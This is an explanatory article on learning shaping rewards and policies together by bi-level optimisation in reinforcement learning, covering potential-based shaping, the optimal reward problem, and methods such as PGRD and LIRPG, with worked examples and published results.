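# Learning a shaping reward and a policy together by bi-level optimisation

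## Reward shaping as a problem with two levels

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total of some numerical reward. Reward shaping adds an extra reward to the one that defines the task, so that the agent gets useful feedback sooner and learns faster. A badly chosen extra reward can teach the wrong behaviour, and finding a good one by hand takes many attempts. Bi-level optimisation automates this choice with two nested loops. The inner loop trains the agent on the combined reward, and the outer loop adjusts the extra reward according to how well the trained agent does on the original task.

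### Agents, policies and returns

The usual mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward r(s, a), a distribution of starting states and a discount factor γ. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. For a robot arm, the state might be the angles and speeds of the joints. The function r is the true reward, which defines the task.

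A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It assigns a probability π(a | s; θ) to each action in each state, and the policy parameters θ are the numbers that fix the rule, typically the weights of a neural network. An agent that follows a policy receives a sequence of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, whose discounted sum is the return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward after 100 steps counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. The true return of a policy is the expected value of the discounted sum of rewards G, written J(θ) = E[G], and the aim of ordinary reinforcement learning is to maximise it.

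One family of methods does this by small steps in θ, each in the direction that raises J fastest. That direction is the policy gradient, which Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, write as:

∇J(θ) = E[ ∇ log π(a | s; θ) · Q(s, a) ]

Here ∇ stands for the derivatives with respect to θ, and Q(s, a) is the agent's expected return if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Each update makes an action more likely in proportion to the return that tends to follow it.

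Nobody hands the agent the values of Q, so it has to estimate them. It can average the returns it happened to get, which is noisy, or it can maintain a critic, a learned estimate of future reward. A common rule corrects the critic after every step, with a small step size α:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The bracket is the gap between the old estimate and a slightly better informed one, made of the reward just received and the estimate for the next state and action. (Some of the older papers below use "critic" for the component that issues the reward, which is a different thing.)

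### Sparse rewards and bonuses that backfire

These formulas show why rare rewards make learning difficult. Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and success requires 20 correct binary choices in a row. An untrained agent that chooses at random succeeds about once in a million attempts. Until the first success, every observed return is zero, so the gradient estimated from those returns is also zero and the policy doesn't change. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), a survey of the field, gives robotic manipulation as a typical case, where the robot registers success only after reaching, grasping and placing in sequence. Even after a success, the delay makes it unclear which actions contributed to it.

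A shaping reward F gives the agent feedback when the task reward r gives none. The agent trains on the shaped reward r + F, but the designer still judges it by r alone. Sorg's (2011) doctoral thesis, *The Optimal Reward Problem*, uses chess as an example. A reward for winning matches the goal, but it arrives only once per game. A bonus for capturing the opponent's queen arrives much earlier and usually steers the agent toward winning, even though capturing the queen is not itself the goal.

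A shaping reward can lead an agent away from the goal. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on a 1999 paper of the same name, gives the example of a track of four positions that leads to a goal. Each step along the track has a reward of −1, and the last step into the goal has a reward of 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for each step forward along the track. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back still gives −1, so going forward and back again gives a total of 1. Without discounting, an agent that shuttles between two positions forever collects an unlimited shaped return and never reaches the goal. Discounting prevents this only if it is strong enough. At γ = 0.99, endless shuttling from the start of the track is worth about 51 and the direct trip to the goal about 103, but at γ = 0.999 the shuttling is worth about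 501 and the trip about 106.

The same thing has happened in practice. Randløv and Alstrøm, whose 1998 account Klassen quotes, trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known failures of shaping to bonuses that lack a particular form. In potential-based shaping, the designer assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state and pays the agent for the change in potential:

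F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

On Klassen's track the potentials might be 0, 3, 6 and 9, with γ = 1. Shaping then adds 3 to the reward for a step forward and subtracts 3 for a step back, so the round trip still has a total reward of −2, as it did before shaping. More generally, for any fixed Φ, under the standard assumptions, a policy is optimal for the shaped reward if and only if it is optimal for the true reward.

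That settles what happens at the optimum, but Bahrpeyma finds much less theory on whether a given F makes the optimum easier to reach. Most potentials don't speed up learning, and some slow it down. A designer who wants faster learning therefore has to compare candidates by their results.

### Two nested maximisations

Let the shaping reward depend on adjustable numbers, the shaping parameters φ, and write Fₜ(φ) for the shaping reward at step t. The shaped return is then

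J̃(θ, φ) = E[ (r₀ + F₀(φ)) + γ(r₁ + F₁(φ)) + γ²(r₂ + F₂(φ)) + … ]

and the bi-level problem reads:

Outer level: choose φ to maximise J(θ*(φ)).

Inner level: θ*(φ) is the θ that maximises J̃(θ, φ).

Hu and colleagues state the problem in this form for the case where a designer has already supplied a shaping reward and the outer loop sets its weight in each situation. The outer objective, J, is the true return without shaping. The parameters φ affect J only through the policy the inner loop produces, so improving φ requires knowing how the trained policy would change with φ.

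In a small example, an agent chooses once between action A, with a true reward of 1, and action B, with a true reward of 0. The shaping adds φ to the reward for B, where φ can be anything from 0 to 2. If the agent picks A with probability p, its true return is p and its shaped return is p + φ(1 − p). The inner loop drives p, and so the true return, to 1 when φ is below 1 and to 0 when φ is above 1. At exactly φ = 1, every p gives the same shaped return. The outer loop should therefore settle on some φ below 1.

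Suppose φ and p are maximised at the same time. If the objective is the shaped return, the best choice is φ = 2 and p = 0, which gives a shaped return of 2 and a true return of 0. The reward has become more generous and the behaviour worse. If the objective is the true return, φ has no effect because J = p, and the problem becomes ordinary reinforcement learning without shaping. Neither is the problem the designer wanted to solve. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012) give the general reason for nesting the two searches. A policy is good or bad only relative to some reward, so the search for policies has to run inside the search for rewards.

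Tuning by hand already has this nested form, with a person as the outer loop. Hu and colleagues describe a designer who trains an agent for the video game Doom and must assign reward values to picking up objects, shooting, losing health and losing ammunition. The right values aren't known in advance, so the designer trains an agent, watches it play, changes the values and trains again. Each attempt requires a training run, so in practice the designer can adjust only a few values, and only coarsely. An automatic outer loop can adjust a separate value for every state. If it can estimate a derivative, it can also determine whether to raise or lower each value without trying every alternative.

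Bi-level optimisation cannot correct errors in the true reward. Sorg illustrates this problem with a self-driving car that uses the hard shoulder because its designer never thought to forbid it, but sets the problem aside by assuming that designers know their own preferences. An outer loop that scores policies on the same incomplete reward would count driving on the hard shoulder as a success.

### The optimal reward problem

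The search for a reward that differs from the goal took its modern form in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009). Singh, Lewis and Barto asked which built-in rewards would best serve an animal's fitness, meaning its reproductive success. They simulated agents on a grid of 36 squares with food in one corner and water in another. An agent's fitness rose by one for each time step it was not hungry. Water did not add to fitness directly, but a thirsty agent could not eat.

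The three researchers tried 3,240 reward functions over agent lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Many produced fitter agents than the best reward based on hunger alone, and every one that did so penalised thirst. The size of the penalty mattered a good deal. A penalty of about 0.04 worked best, with rewards ranging from −1 to 1, and some reward functions made avoiding thirst so attractive that the agents did not eat often enough.

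Sorg restates the idea for engineers and separates the designer's reward r, which evaluates the agent, from the agent's reward R, which guides its learning. Standard practice uses the same reward for both. The optimal reward problem is to choose, from a permitted set, the R that leads to the highest expected return on r. Since R = r + (R − r), choosing R without restriction amounts to choosing the shaping reward R − r without restriction. If the permitted set includes r, the best reward in the set cannot do worse than r.

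Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argue in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that an agent can do better with a reward different from the true objective, because that reward can compensate for the limits real agents have. The paper and Sorg's thesis test this for several kinds of limit.

The clearest case is a planning agent in a small maze of three corridors, looking for a worm that reappears at the end of a different corridor each time the agent eats it. The agent plans by looking a fixed number of steps ahead, and from the worst position it needs to look 8 steps ahead to find the worm. With a shorter horizon and only the true reward, the agent often sees no reward and moves at random. Sorg and colleagues added a bonus for actions the agent had not tried recently in its current state, which made it search the maze systematically. In some cases the bonus improved performance at least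 as much as planning two steps further ahead. The bonus made no difference at a planning depth of 0, where the agent ignores its reward, or at depths of 8 and beyond. It helped most at depths in between.

In a second experiment the agent could plan as far as it liked but could not see the worm from a distance, and it kept no record of where it had already looked. Its average reward per step was:

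| Agent | True reward per step |
|---|---|
| Trained on the true reward | 0.0000086 |
| Random actions | 0.0060 |
| Trained on the best reward found | 0.0745 |
| Full memory of past observations | 0.1153 |

The agent that trained on the true reward did far worse than chance because it kept returning to the same empty place. The best reward found had a weight of 0.989 on the bonus for neglected actions and only 0.147 on eating. Part of its advantage comes from using a bonus that depends on past visits, which indirectly gives the agent some of the memory it lacked.

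The third limit is data. When data is limited, the best reward can penalise what the designer's reward favours. In Sorg's Fish-or-Bait task, the designer's reward is 0.04 for eating a worm and 1 for eating a fish, but the agent must first fetch a worm and carry it past some barriers to catch a fish. Sorg searched for the best reward separately for agents with lifetimes from 1,000 to 50,000 steps. For lifetimes between about 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best reward heavily penalised eating fish, because an agent can learn to fish in that time but has too little time left to benefit. From 26,000 steps, the best reward encouraged eating fish and discouraged eating worms. With the designer's reward, fishing became the main behaviour only at around 40,000 steps, even after Sorg had tuned that reward's baseline.

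All three results depend on the agent falling short of what it could in principle achieve. An unlimited agent that trains on the true reward alone already reaches the highest J of any available policy. Shaping cannot improve on this, because θ*(φ) is one of those policies for every φ.

Read literally, then, the bi-level problem has a trivial solution, which is to set the shaping to zero. In the two-action example, φ = 0 already gives a true return of 1. Zero shaping is still optimal when a small neural network limits which policies the agent can represent, provided that the agent perfectly maximises the true reward over those policies and the shaping does not widen the set, as the bonus for neglected actions did. Learned shaping helps when training stops early, or when the agent explores too little or plans with a faulty model. In practice, θ*(φ) therefore stands for the policy that an imperfect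 training run produces, and the best φ depends on the training procedure as well as on the task.

Searching for a good reward also takes computation. Most of these experiments searched by brute force, running a new simulation for each candidate, although Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, soon replaced this with gradient steps during a single lifetime. Bratman and colleagues call it weak mitigation when a better reward exists, and strong mitigation when the agent still does better after the search has used part of its own computing budget. They compared agents with equal limits on processor time per decision. In several small worlds and in the board game Othello, agents that used some of that time to learn a reward did better than agents that used all of it to plan. They designed the small worlds to bring out this effect, so the results show that strong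 mitigation can happen but give little evidence of how often it does.

### The training cycle

Solving the inner problem to the end for every trial value of φ would mean a full training run per adjustment. Hu and colleagues alternate instead, holding the shaping fixed while the policy improves and then the policy fixed while the shaping improves. One round has four steps:

1. **Collect experience.** The agent acts with its current policy, and the program records the states, the actions and the true reward separately from the shaping reward.
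2. **Update the policy.** The inner loop takes one or more gradient steps on θ to raise the shaped return.
3. **Score on the true reward.** The outer loop estimates the true return of the updated policy, with the shaping left out.
4. **Update the shaping.** The outer loop changes φ in the direction that it estimates will raise this score, and the agent goes back to collecting experience under the new shaped reward.

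## Choosing what the outer loop may change and how it is scored

Before training starts, the designer must decide which parts of the shaping reward the outer loop may adjust and which score it should raise. More adjustable parameters allow better shaping, but they take more data to set, and some combinations of them have no effect on the trained policy.

### From one weight to a neural network

Let f(s, a) be a heuristic reward that the designer already has, such as a bonus for moving towards the goal. The common forms of the shaping reward F, in order of growing freedom, are:

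| What the outer loop adjusts | Shaping reward F | Number of parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One weight | φ f(s, a) | 1 |
| One weight per heuristic | φ₁f₁(s, a) + … + φₖfₖ(s, a) | k |
| A weight that varies with state and action | w(s, a; φ) f(s, a) | One per state-action pair, or the size of a network |
| The whole shaping reward | F(s, a; φ) | One per state-action pair, or the size of a network |

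A single weight can strengthen a heuristic, switch it off or reverse it. The two-action example uses one such weight, with f equal to 0 for action A and 1 for action B. A designer can find a good weight by training agents with a few different values. But if moving towards the goal is right in the open and wrong in a dead end, no single weight suits both places.

With several heuristics, the outer loop can also trade one against another. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trains simulated robots and uses their sensor readings and motor commands as the heuristics, with one weight for each. This requires no knowledge of the task, but it limits what the shaping can express, because a weighted sum of readings can favour a faster or slower joint but not a moderate speed over both extremes.

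A weight that varies with the state can preserve the heuristic in the open and reverse it in the dead end. BiPaRS, Hu and colleagues' method, learns such weights. They have no effect where f is zero, so the heuristic still has to be nonzero in the states that matter.

A free reward doesn't need a heuristic and can represent almost any preference, but it has by far the most parameters to learn. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) trains several reward networks together, each with about 130,000 parameters.

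With more parameters, the outer loop needs more episodes to estimate its gradient equally well. As a rough calculation, suppose it uses n episodes and the error in each of the gradient's d components has variance v/n. The expected squared length of the whole error is then dv/n, so 100 times as many parameters require about 100 times as many episodes to keep the total error the same. If every state has its own parameter, the outer loop also learns nothing about states the agent doesn't visit. A network shares parameters between states and so needs fewer visits to each, but correcting the reward in one state also changes it in others.

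### Changes that leave the policy the same

The outer score depends on φ only through the trained policy. A change to φ that leaves this policy the same therefore doesn't affect the score, so noise can move φ far in that direction without being corrected.

Suppose each action in the two-action example has its own parameter, so that the shaped rewards are 1 + φ₁ for A and φ₂ for B. Adding 5 to both parameters doesn't change the choice, because the choice depends only on the gap between the two rewards. Multiplying both shaped rewards by 10 doesn't change which one is larger either.

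*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which changes to the reward have no effect in general. If the agent maximises its return exactly, the set of optimal policies stays the same under any change that keeps the same actions best in every state. Multiplying the whole shaped reward by a positive constant does this, as do adding a potential term and many other changes. With the single parameter φ on action B, the true return changes only at φ = 1. Its derivative is zero everywhere else, so a gradient-based method gets no information from it.

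Entropy regularisation removes much of this flatness. It adds a bonus of τ times the policy's entropy, which measures how random the choice of action is. The best probability of choosing A then becomes

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(1 − φ)/τ))

At τ = 0.5, this gives p = 0.88 for φ = 0 and p = 0.73 for φ = 0.5, so the true return now falls smoothly as φ rises. Potential terms still don't change the optimum, as Skalse and colleagues prove, but scaling does. Multiplying both shaped rewards by 4 at φ = 0.5 raises p from 0.73 to 0.98, the same effect as dividing τ by 4. Increasing the multiplier further always raises the true return slightly, so an outer loop that controls the scale has no finite best setting.

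The number of useless directions can be large. In a maze with 100 states and four actions, a free reward F(s, a) has 400 parameters. A potential has one number per state, so 100 independent directions in this space only add potential terms. The remaining 300 match the number of free parameters in the policy, which has three independent probabilities in each state.

If F also depends on the next state, it can change in more ways without affecting the expected reward. For example, when an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, raising the reward for reaching one by 1 and lowering it for the other by 1 leaves the expected reward unchanged. Such changes do no harm until someone reuses the learned reward in another environment. Skalse and colleagues prove that they can give the reward almost any expected value wherever the new environment has different transition probabilities.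 A reward that depends only on s and a doesn't allow these changes.

These results apply to policies trained to the optimum. When training stops early, a potential term can speed up or slow down learning, and in a plain policy-gradient method a larger reward acts like a larger step size. Both therefore affect the outer score, but a setting that scores well may suit only that run length or step size.

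There are several ways to stop the drift:

- **Bounds** keep φ within a fixed range. Usaratniwart and colleagues limit each weight to between −5 and 5. This keeps the parameters finite, although directions inside the range can still be flat.
- **Normalisation** removes a direction altogether. In the two-action example, the designer can require φ₁ + φ₂ = 0, which leaves only the gap between them to learn. Putting all heuristics on a common scale also makes their weights comparable.
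- **An outer penalty** subtracts a small multiple of the squared size of F from the score. Among all pairs φ₁ and φ₂ with the same gap, it selects the pair with φ₁ = −φ₂. It also discourages large scales, at the price of some true return if the penalty is too heavy.

*Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (Banihashem, Singla and colleagues, 2022) uses a related penalty, the distance between the designed reward and the original one. It also deals with ties, such as the one at φ = 1 in the two-action example, where the outer score has no definite value. To rule this out, the inner optimum must be unique or all inner optima must have the same outer score, as stated in *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

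Banihashem and colleagues instead assume that the agent picks the worst policy among all those whose shaped return is within a margin of the best. With a margin of 0.1, φ = 0.95 scores 0, because choosing B loses the agent only 0.05 of shaped return. This worst case is hard to compute in larger problems. When the designer also forbids certain actions, finding even an approximately optimal reward is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

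### Choosing the outer score

The true return is the natural outer score. If the program records states and actions as well as true rewards, the scoring episodes can also supply a gradient. With a sparse reward, though, every early episode may score zero, which leaves the outer loop with no signal to learn from.

Some tasks report only success or failure at the end of an episode. This result is easy to record and hard to misread, but it gives little information per episode. To separate success rates of 52% and 50% by two standard errors, the designer needs about 5,000 episodes for each policy. The success rate also counts fast and slow successes equally.

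A designer who cares about new conditions can score the policy in environments it did not train in. Usaratniwart and colleagues did this with four robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The policy trained under one standard setting of the physics. The outer loop received only the total true reward from 25 other environments, in which two physical properties, such as mass and friction, ranged from 0.1 to 3 times their normal values. They motivate this with clients who will share a performance figure but not their raw data. The final test used 100 further environments:

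| Task | True reward, one environment | Learned shaping, one environment | True reward, 26 environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | 527 | 927 | 907 |
| Hopper | 622 | 1,674 | 1,260 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,563 | 3,992 | 4,956 |
| Ant | 2,155 | 2,566 | 2,741 |

The agents with learned shaping beat ordinary training on all four tasks and roughly matched agents that trained directly in all 26 environments. The search took up to about 490 million training steps, compared with 30 million for the ordinary agent. It ran for up to 100 rounds with 60 candidate settings of the weights in each, and each candidate needed 81,920 training steps and 100 scoring episodes.

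The comparison also doesn't show how much of the gain came from the shaping. The method keeps the best-scoring policy out of 60 in every round, which could improve the result even if the reward never changed. Usaratniwart and colleagues acknowledge this but did not run the control that would separate the two effects.

When no numerical true reward exists, the outer loop can use people's judgements instead. In *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity*, the outer score measures how well the learned reward predicts which of two stretches of behaviour a labeller prefers. To reduce the number of labels needed, the method selects the pairs on which its reward networks disagree most. A later section discusses how the outer score can itself be wrong.

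### Keeping or reweighting the true reward

In most designs the agent trains on r + F, where the true reward r has a fixed weight of 1. If F starts at zero, training starts as ordinary reinforcement learning, and the true reward sets a scale for the shaping. The theory is also better developed for this case. Bahrpeyma notes that the standard theorems on potential-based shaping apply directly only when F is added to the true reward, not when F replaces it. A method that replaces the reward needs its own proof.

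Fixing the weight on r in the shaped reward r + F doesn't by itself preserve the goal, because an unconstrained network can learn F = −2r, which turns the shaped reward into −r. It can also learn F = 3r, which changes the scale to 4r. Keeping r is most useful when F is small or has a restricted form.

Reweighting makes sense when the true reward measures the result well but is a poor guide to individual steps. This can happen when rewards arrive late, or when the agent has too little time to benefit from what the reward favours, as in Sorg's fishing task. The outer score should still use the original reward r. BARFI, described in a later section, also learns the discount factor the agent trains with.

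### Self-designed rewards with an exploration bonus

A learned reward can only build on true rewards the agent has already found. Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a doctoral thesis, adds a second term to help the agent find them. The agent trains on

r(s, a) + F(s, a; φ) + B(s)

where B is a bonus for rarely visited states, equal to λ/√N(s). The count N(s) is the number of visits to s plus a constant that caps the bonus at a chosen maximum. With λ and the maximum both set to 1, the bonus is 1 before the first visit, 0.5 after three visits and 0.1 after 99. The outer loop doesn't adjust it.

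To update F, Devidze works out how one step of a simplified learner would change the true return. After some approximations, each recorded action a in state s changes φ by

η π(a | s) [G − V(s)] ∇[ F(s, a; φ) − Σ_b π(b | s) F(s, b; φ) ]

Here η is a step size, G is the true return from that point on, V(s) is an estimate of the average return from s, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to φ. If the action did better than average, the update raises its learned reward relative to the other actions in that state. In the two-action example with p = 0.5, η = 1 and a separate F for each action, choosing A earns 1, compared with an average of 0.5. The update adds 0.125 to F for A and subtracts 0.125 from F for B. The two changes sum to zero, so the update has a built-in normalisation. It also needs no derivatives of the agent's policy, so it works with agents that don't learn by policy gradients.

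Devidze proves how much the two terms help in a simple case. An agent starts part-way along a chain of states, with the only reward at the right-hand end. For 20 states to the right of the start and 40 to the left, the theorem gives these numbers of steps to learn the best policy:

| Training reward | Steps needed |
|---|---|
| True reward only | At least 524,288 on average |
| True reward and learned reward | At least 524,288 on average |
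| True reward and exploration bonus | 1,240 |
| All three | At most 62 |

The learned reward is useless on its own because the agent must first reach the goal by chance. The bonus helps the agent reach the goal, but keeps sending it to unvisited states afterwards. With both terms, the agent needs to reach the goal only once. The theorem covers simplified versions of the algorithms in a deterministic chain, so the exact ratios won't carry over to other tasks.

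Devidze also ran experiments on a chain, a grid of four rooms and a line where the agent must pick the right key out of ten before going to the goal. Some versions contained a distractor with a reward of 0.01, compared with 1 for the goal. The combination learned faster than either term alone and faster than the rival methods in every setting. On the line with distractors, the learned rewards without a bonus did worse than no shaping because they had reinforced the small reward the agent found first. These tasks are all small, and Devidze leaves tests on harder ones and an analysis of the method's stability to future work.

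### Shaping from an agent's mistakes

Liu and Zhu (2025), in *UTILITY*, take their heuristic from a failed training run. They first train an agent with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm with entropy regularisation, until it stops improving. From its recorded behaviour, inverse reinforcement learning then infers a reward r̂ for which that behaviour would have been optimal. The difference r − r̂ shows where the agent acted as if it had a different goal. The new shaped reward is

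r(s, a) + w(s, a; φ) [r(s, a) − r̂(s, a)]

The same expression equals (1 + w)r − w r̂, so the outer loop reweights the true reward separately for each state and action. Suppose the agent in the two-action example got stuck on B, and the inferred reward is 0 for A and 1 for B. Then r − r̂ is 1 for A and −1 for B. With w = 0.5, the shaped rewards are 1.5 for A and −0.5 for B, which doubles the gap in favour of A from 1 to 2.

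Liu and Zhu also look for single mistakes. For each recorded action they estimate

l(s, a) = max_b Q(s, b) − Q(s, a)

where Q is the expected true return under a policy that imitates the failed agent. A positive value means that some other action would have been better, and they call such a pair misleading. The most misleading pairs carry a cost, and the new policy must keep its expected total cost C(θ) within a budget b. The outer level of the bi-level problem stays the same, and the inner level gains a constraint:

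Inner level: θ*(φ) is the θ that maximises the shaped return plus the entropy bonus, subject to C(θ) ≤ b.

Liu and Zhu prove that the entropy bonus makes the inner optimum unique even with the constraint. They solve the problem with three nested loops. The innermost loop trains the policy on the shaped reward minus λ times the cost. The middle loop raises λ when the policy is over its budget and lowers it when the policy is under. The outermost loop updates φ. To save time, each policy training run starts from the previous run's policy.

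They tested the method on four MuJoCo robots with episodes of 100 steps. In the delayed versions of the tasks, the agent receives its reward only once every 20 steps, as a lump sum. The true returns, averaged over five runs, were:

| Delayed task | Original agent | Free learned reward | Shaping with r − r̂ | Cost constraint only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 383 | 611 | 696 | 422 | 716 |
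| Hopper | 193 | 255 | 289 | 210 | 318 |
| Walker2d | 135 | 191 | 211 | 176 | 243 |
| Ant | 68 | 77 | 88 | 75 | 106 |

Most of the improvement comes from the shaping. An unrestricted learned reward achieved 45% to 74% of the gain from shaping with r − r̂, which supports the view that a restricted form is easier to learn. The full method also helped with rewards at every step, though less on HalfCheetah, where the return rose from 686 to 824.

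What the cost penalises also affects performance. When Liu and Zhu put the cost on the states with the most influence on the return instead of on the mistakes, the agent did worse than the original on three of the four delayed tasks. Influential states include those that lead to high rewards.

The inferred reward r̂ has a weakness that follows from the results of Skalse and colleagues. An agent's behaviour cannot reveal potential terms, so many different r̂ explain the same failed run equally well. A potential term multiplied by a constant w still leaves the best policy unchanged, but if w varies between states and actions, the product is generally no longer a potential term and can change which policy is best. The outer loop's starting point can therefore depend on which of these equally good r̂ was inferred.

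## Computing the outer gradient through a few policy updates

The outer loop needs the hypergradient, which is the derivative of the true return with respect to the shaping parameters φ. Because φ affects the true return only through the policy, the chain rule makes the hypergradient the product of the policy's effect on the return and φ's effect on the policy. An ordinary policy gradient estimates the first factor. The second is harder to obtain, because a trained policy results from thousands of noisy updates. A short-horizon meta-gradient therefore follows the effect of φ through only one or a few updates.

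### Differentiating through a planner

Sorg and colleagues avoided policy updates. Their 2010 method, Policy Gradient for Reward Design (PGRD), applies to an agent that has a model of its environment and plans h steps ahead before each action. The planner gives every action a score Qₕ(s, a), the highest return it predicts over those steps under the learned reward R(s, a; φ). The agent then picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Qₕ(s, a)/τ), so higher-scoring actions are more likely.

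Such an agent has no separate policy parameters. For a given model and planning depth, the reward determines the behaviour, so PGRD treats the reward parameters as policy parameters and learns only those. The derivative of the scores with respect to φ follows a recursion:

∇Qₕ(s, a) = ∇R(s, a; φ) + γ Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) ∇Qₕ₋₁(s′, b)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, P̂ is the agent's model, and b is the planner's best action in s′. The search can compute these derivatives as it computes the scores. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, ∇Qₕ is the expected discounted sum of those features along the agent's plan, under P̂.

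After each action, PGRD adds the gradient of that action's log-probability to a decaying running sum. It then moves φ along this sum in proportion to the true reward just received. Sorg and colleagues prove that φ converges under standard assumptions, typically to a local optimum of the true return.

They tested PGRD in a small worm maze like the one described earlier, where planning six steps ahead is enough to find the worm. Learning the reward raised the true return at every depth below 6 and made no difference at depth 6. With a separate reward for every state and action, agents of all depths approached the best possible return. They did so even with a faulty model that left out the walls, although learning then took more than ten times as long. The agent with depth 0, which doesn't use its model, learned fastest in that test. At depth 0 the scores are just the rewards, so PGRD becomes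 an ordinary policy-gradient method.

### One policy update

Most agents have no model to plan with and learn a policy by updating its parameters instead. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, extended the idea to such agents. Their algorithm, LIRPG, starts from a single policy update with step size α:

θ′ = θ + α ∇J̃(θ, φ)

The old parameters θ count as constants, so φ affects θ′ only through the shaped return J̃. The chain rule gives

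∇J(θ′) with respect to φ = Dᵀ ∇J(θ′) with respect to θ′

where D is the matrix of derivatives of θ′ with respect to φ. For one recorded episode, D is

D = α Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) · ∇[ F(sₜ, aₜ; φ) + γF(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁; φ) + γ²F(sₜ₊₂, aₜ₊₂; φ) + … ]

The first ∇ in this formula is with respect to θ and the second is with respect to φ. The true reward drops out because it doesn't depend on φ. The formula also contains no second derivatives of the policy, so it takes little more computation than two ordinary policy gradients.

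Raising the shaping reward at one step strengthens the actions that led up to it. The product therefore makes the meta-gradient raise the shaping reward at that step if strengthening those actions would raise the true return of the updated policy, and lower it otherwise.

LIRPG runs as follows:

1. Give θ and φ random starting values.
2. Run an episode with the current policy and record the true rewards.
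3. Estimate the gradient of the shaped return from this episode.
4. Update the policy from θ to θ′.
5. Estimate the gradient of the true return at θ′, using the same episode.
6. Compute D, again from the same episode.
7. Multiply the results of steps 5 and 6, and move φ in that direction with step size β.
8. Continue from step 2 with the new policy and the new shaping.

Step 5 really calls for a new episode, because the old one came from the old policy. To save data, Zheng and colleagues reuse the old episode and correct for the mismatch by importance sampling, which reweights each action by how much more or less likely it has become:

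∇J(θ′) ≈ Σₜ G(sₜ, aₜ) ∇π(aₜ | sₜ; θ′) / π(aₜ | sₜ; θ)

G(sₜ, aₜ) is the true return from step t on. The division corrects for the choice of aₜ but not for the different states and later actions that the new policy would produce, so the estimate is good only if the update is small.

### The calculation for two actions

In the two-action example, only A earns a true reward. Suppose the heuristic is a misleading bonus of 2 for B, and the outer loop learns its weight z. The shaped rewards are then 1 for A and 2z for B (φ = 2z in the earlier notation). They favour B at the starting value z = 1, and favour A only when z is below 0.5.

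A single policy parameter θ, called a logit, sets the probability of A as p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Let θ start at 0, so p = 0.5, and let α = 1. With exact expectations in place of samples, the calculation is:

- The shaped return is p + 2z(1 − p). Its derivative with respect to θ is p(1 − p)(1 − 2z) = −0.25.
- The update moves θ to −0.25 and lowers p from 0.5 to p′ = 0.438.
- The effect of z on the new θ is −2p(1 − p) = −0.5.
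- The effect of the new θ on the true return is p′(1 − p′) = 0.246.
- The meta-gradient is the product, −0.5 × 0.246 = −0.123.

The outer gradient has the right sign, since a smaller bonus for B would have left the policy with a higher true return. An outer step of size 1 lowers z from 1 to 0.877.

If the same calculation starts from p = 0.01, the meta-gradient is only about −0.0002. Its general form is −2p(1 − p) · p′(1 − p′), and both p(1 − p) and p′(1 − p′) are about 25 times smaller than when the calculation starts from p = 0.5. An agent that almost always chooses B hardly responds to a change in the bonus, and a small change in its logit hardly affects its true return. Together these effects make the gradient about 630 times smaller, although the shaping is just as harmful as before.

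The example also shows a weakness of reusing episodes. Suppose each round uses one sampled action and no critic. If the action is A, the update doesn't depend on z, because A carries no bonus. If the action is B, the true return is 0, and so is its estimated gradient. Either way, the meta-gradient is zero. A batch that contains both actions makes it nonzero, as does subtracting an average return from G. Zheng and colleagues used batches and a critic in their experiments. Other methods use separate data for the two levels. *Role-Adaptive Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns a coefficient in the policy's loss through one update, and draws one set of recorded data for the update and another for the score.

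### What LIRPG achieved

Zheng and colleagues added LIRPG to A2C, a standard actor-critic algorithm, and tested it on 15 Atari games, with five runs of 50 million steps per game. The agents with learned rewards beat plain A2C on all 15 games, by more than 10% on nine of them. On every game except Space Invaders and Asterix, they also beat A2C with a constant bonus for staying alive.

The comparison somewhat favours LIRPG. For each game, the researchers tried six weights for the learned reward and four values of another setting, and reported the best result. They left plain A2C at its default settings and tuned the survival bonus on only two games.

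In their second set of experiments, on five simulated MuJoCo robots, Zheng and colleagues didn't tune LIRPG separately for each task. The agents received their accumulated true reward only every 20 steps. Over ten runs, learned rewards clearly improved performance on four robots and worsened it on the fifth, Ant. They leave open when the method helps. Zheng and colleagues also trained the policy on the learned reward alone. Performance was similar on three robots, worse on Hopper and better on HalfCheetah, so the learned reward contained much of the information in the true one.

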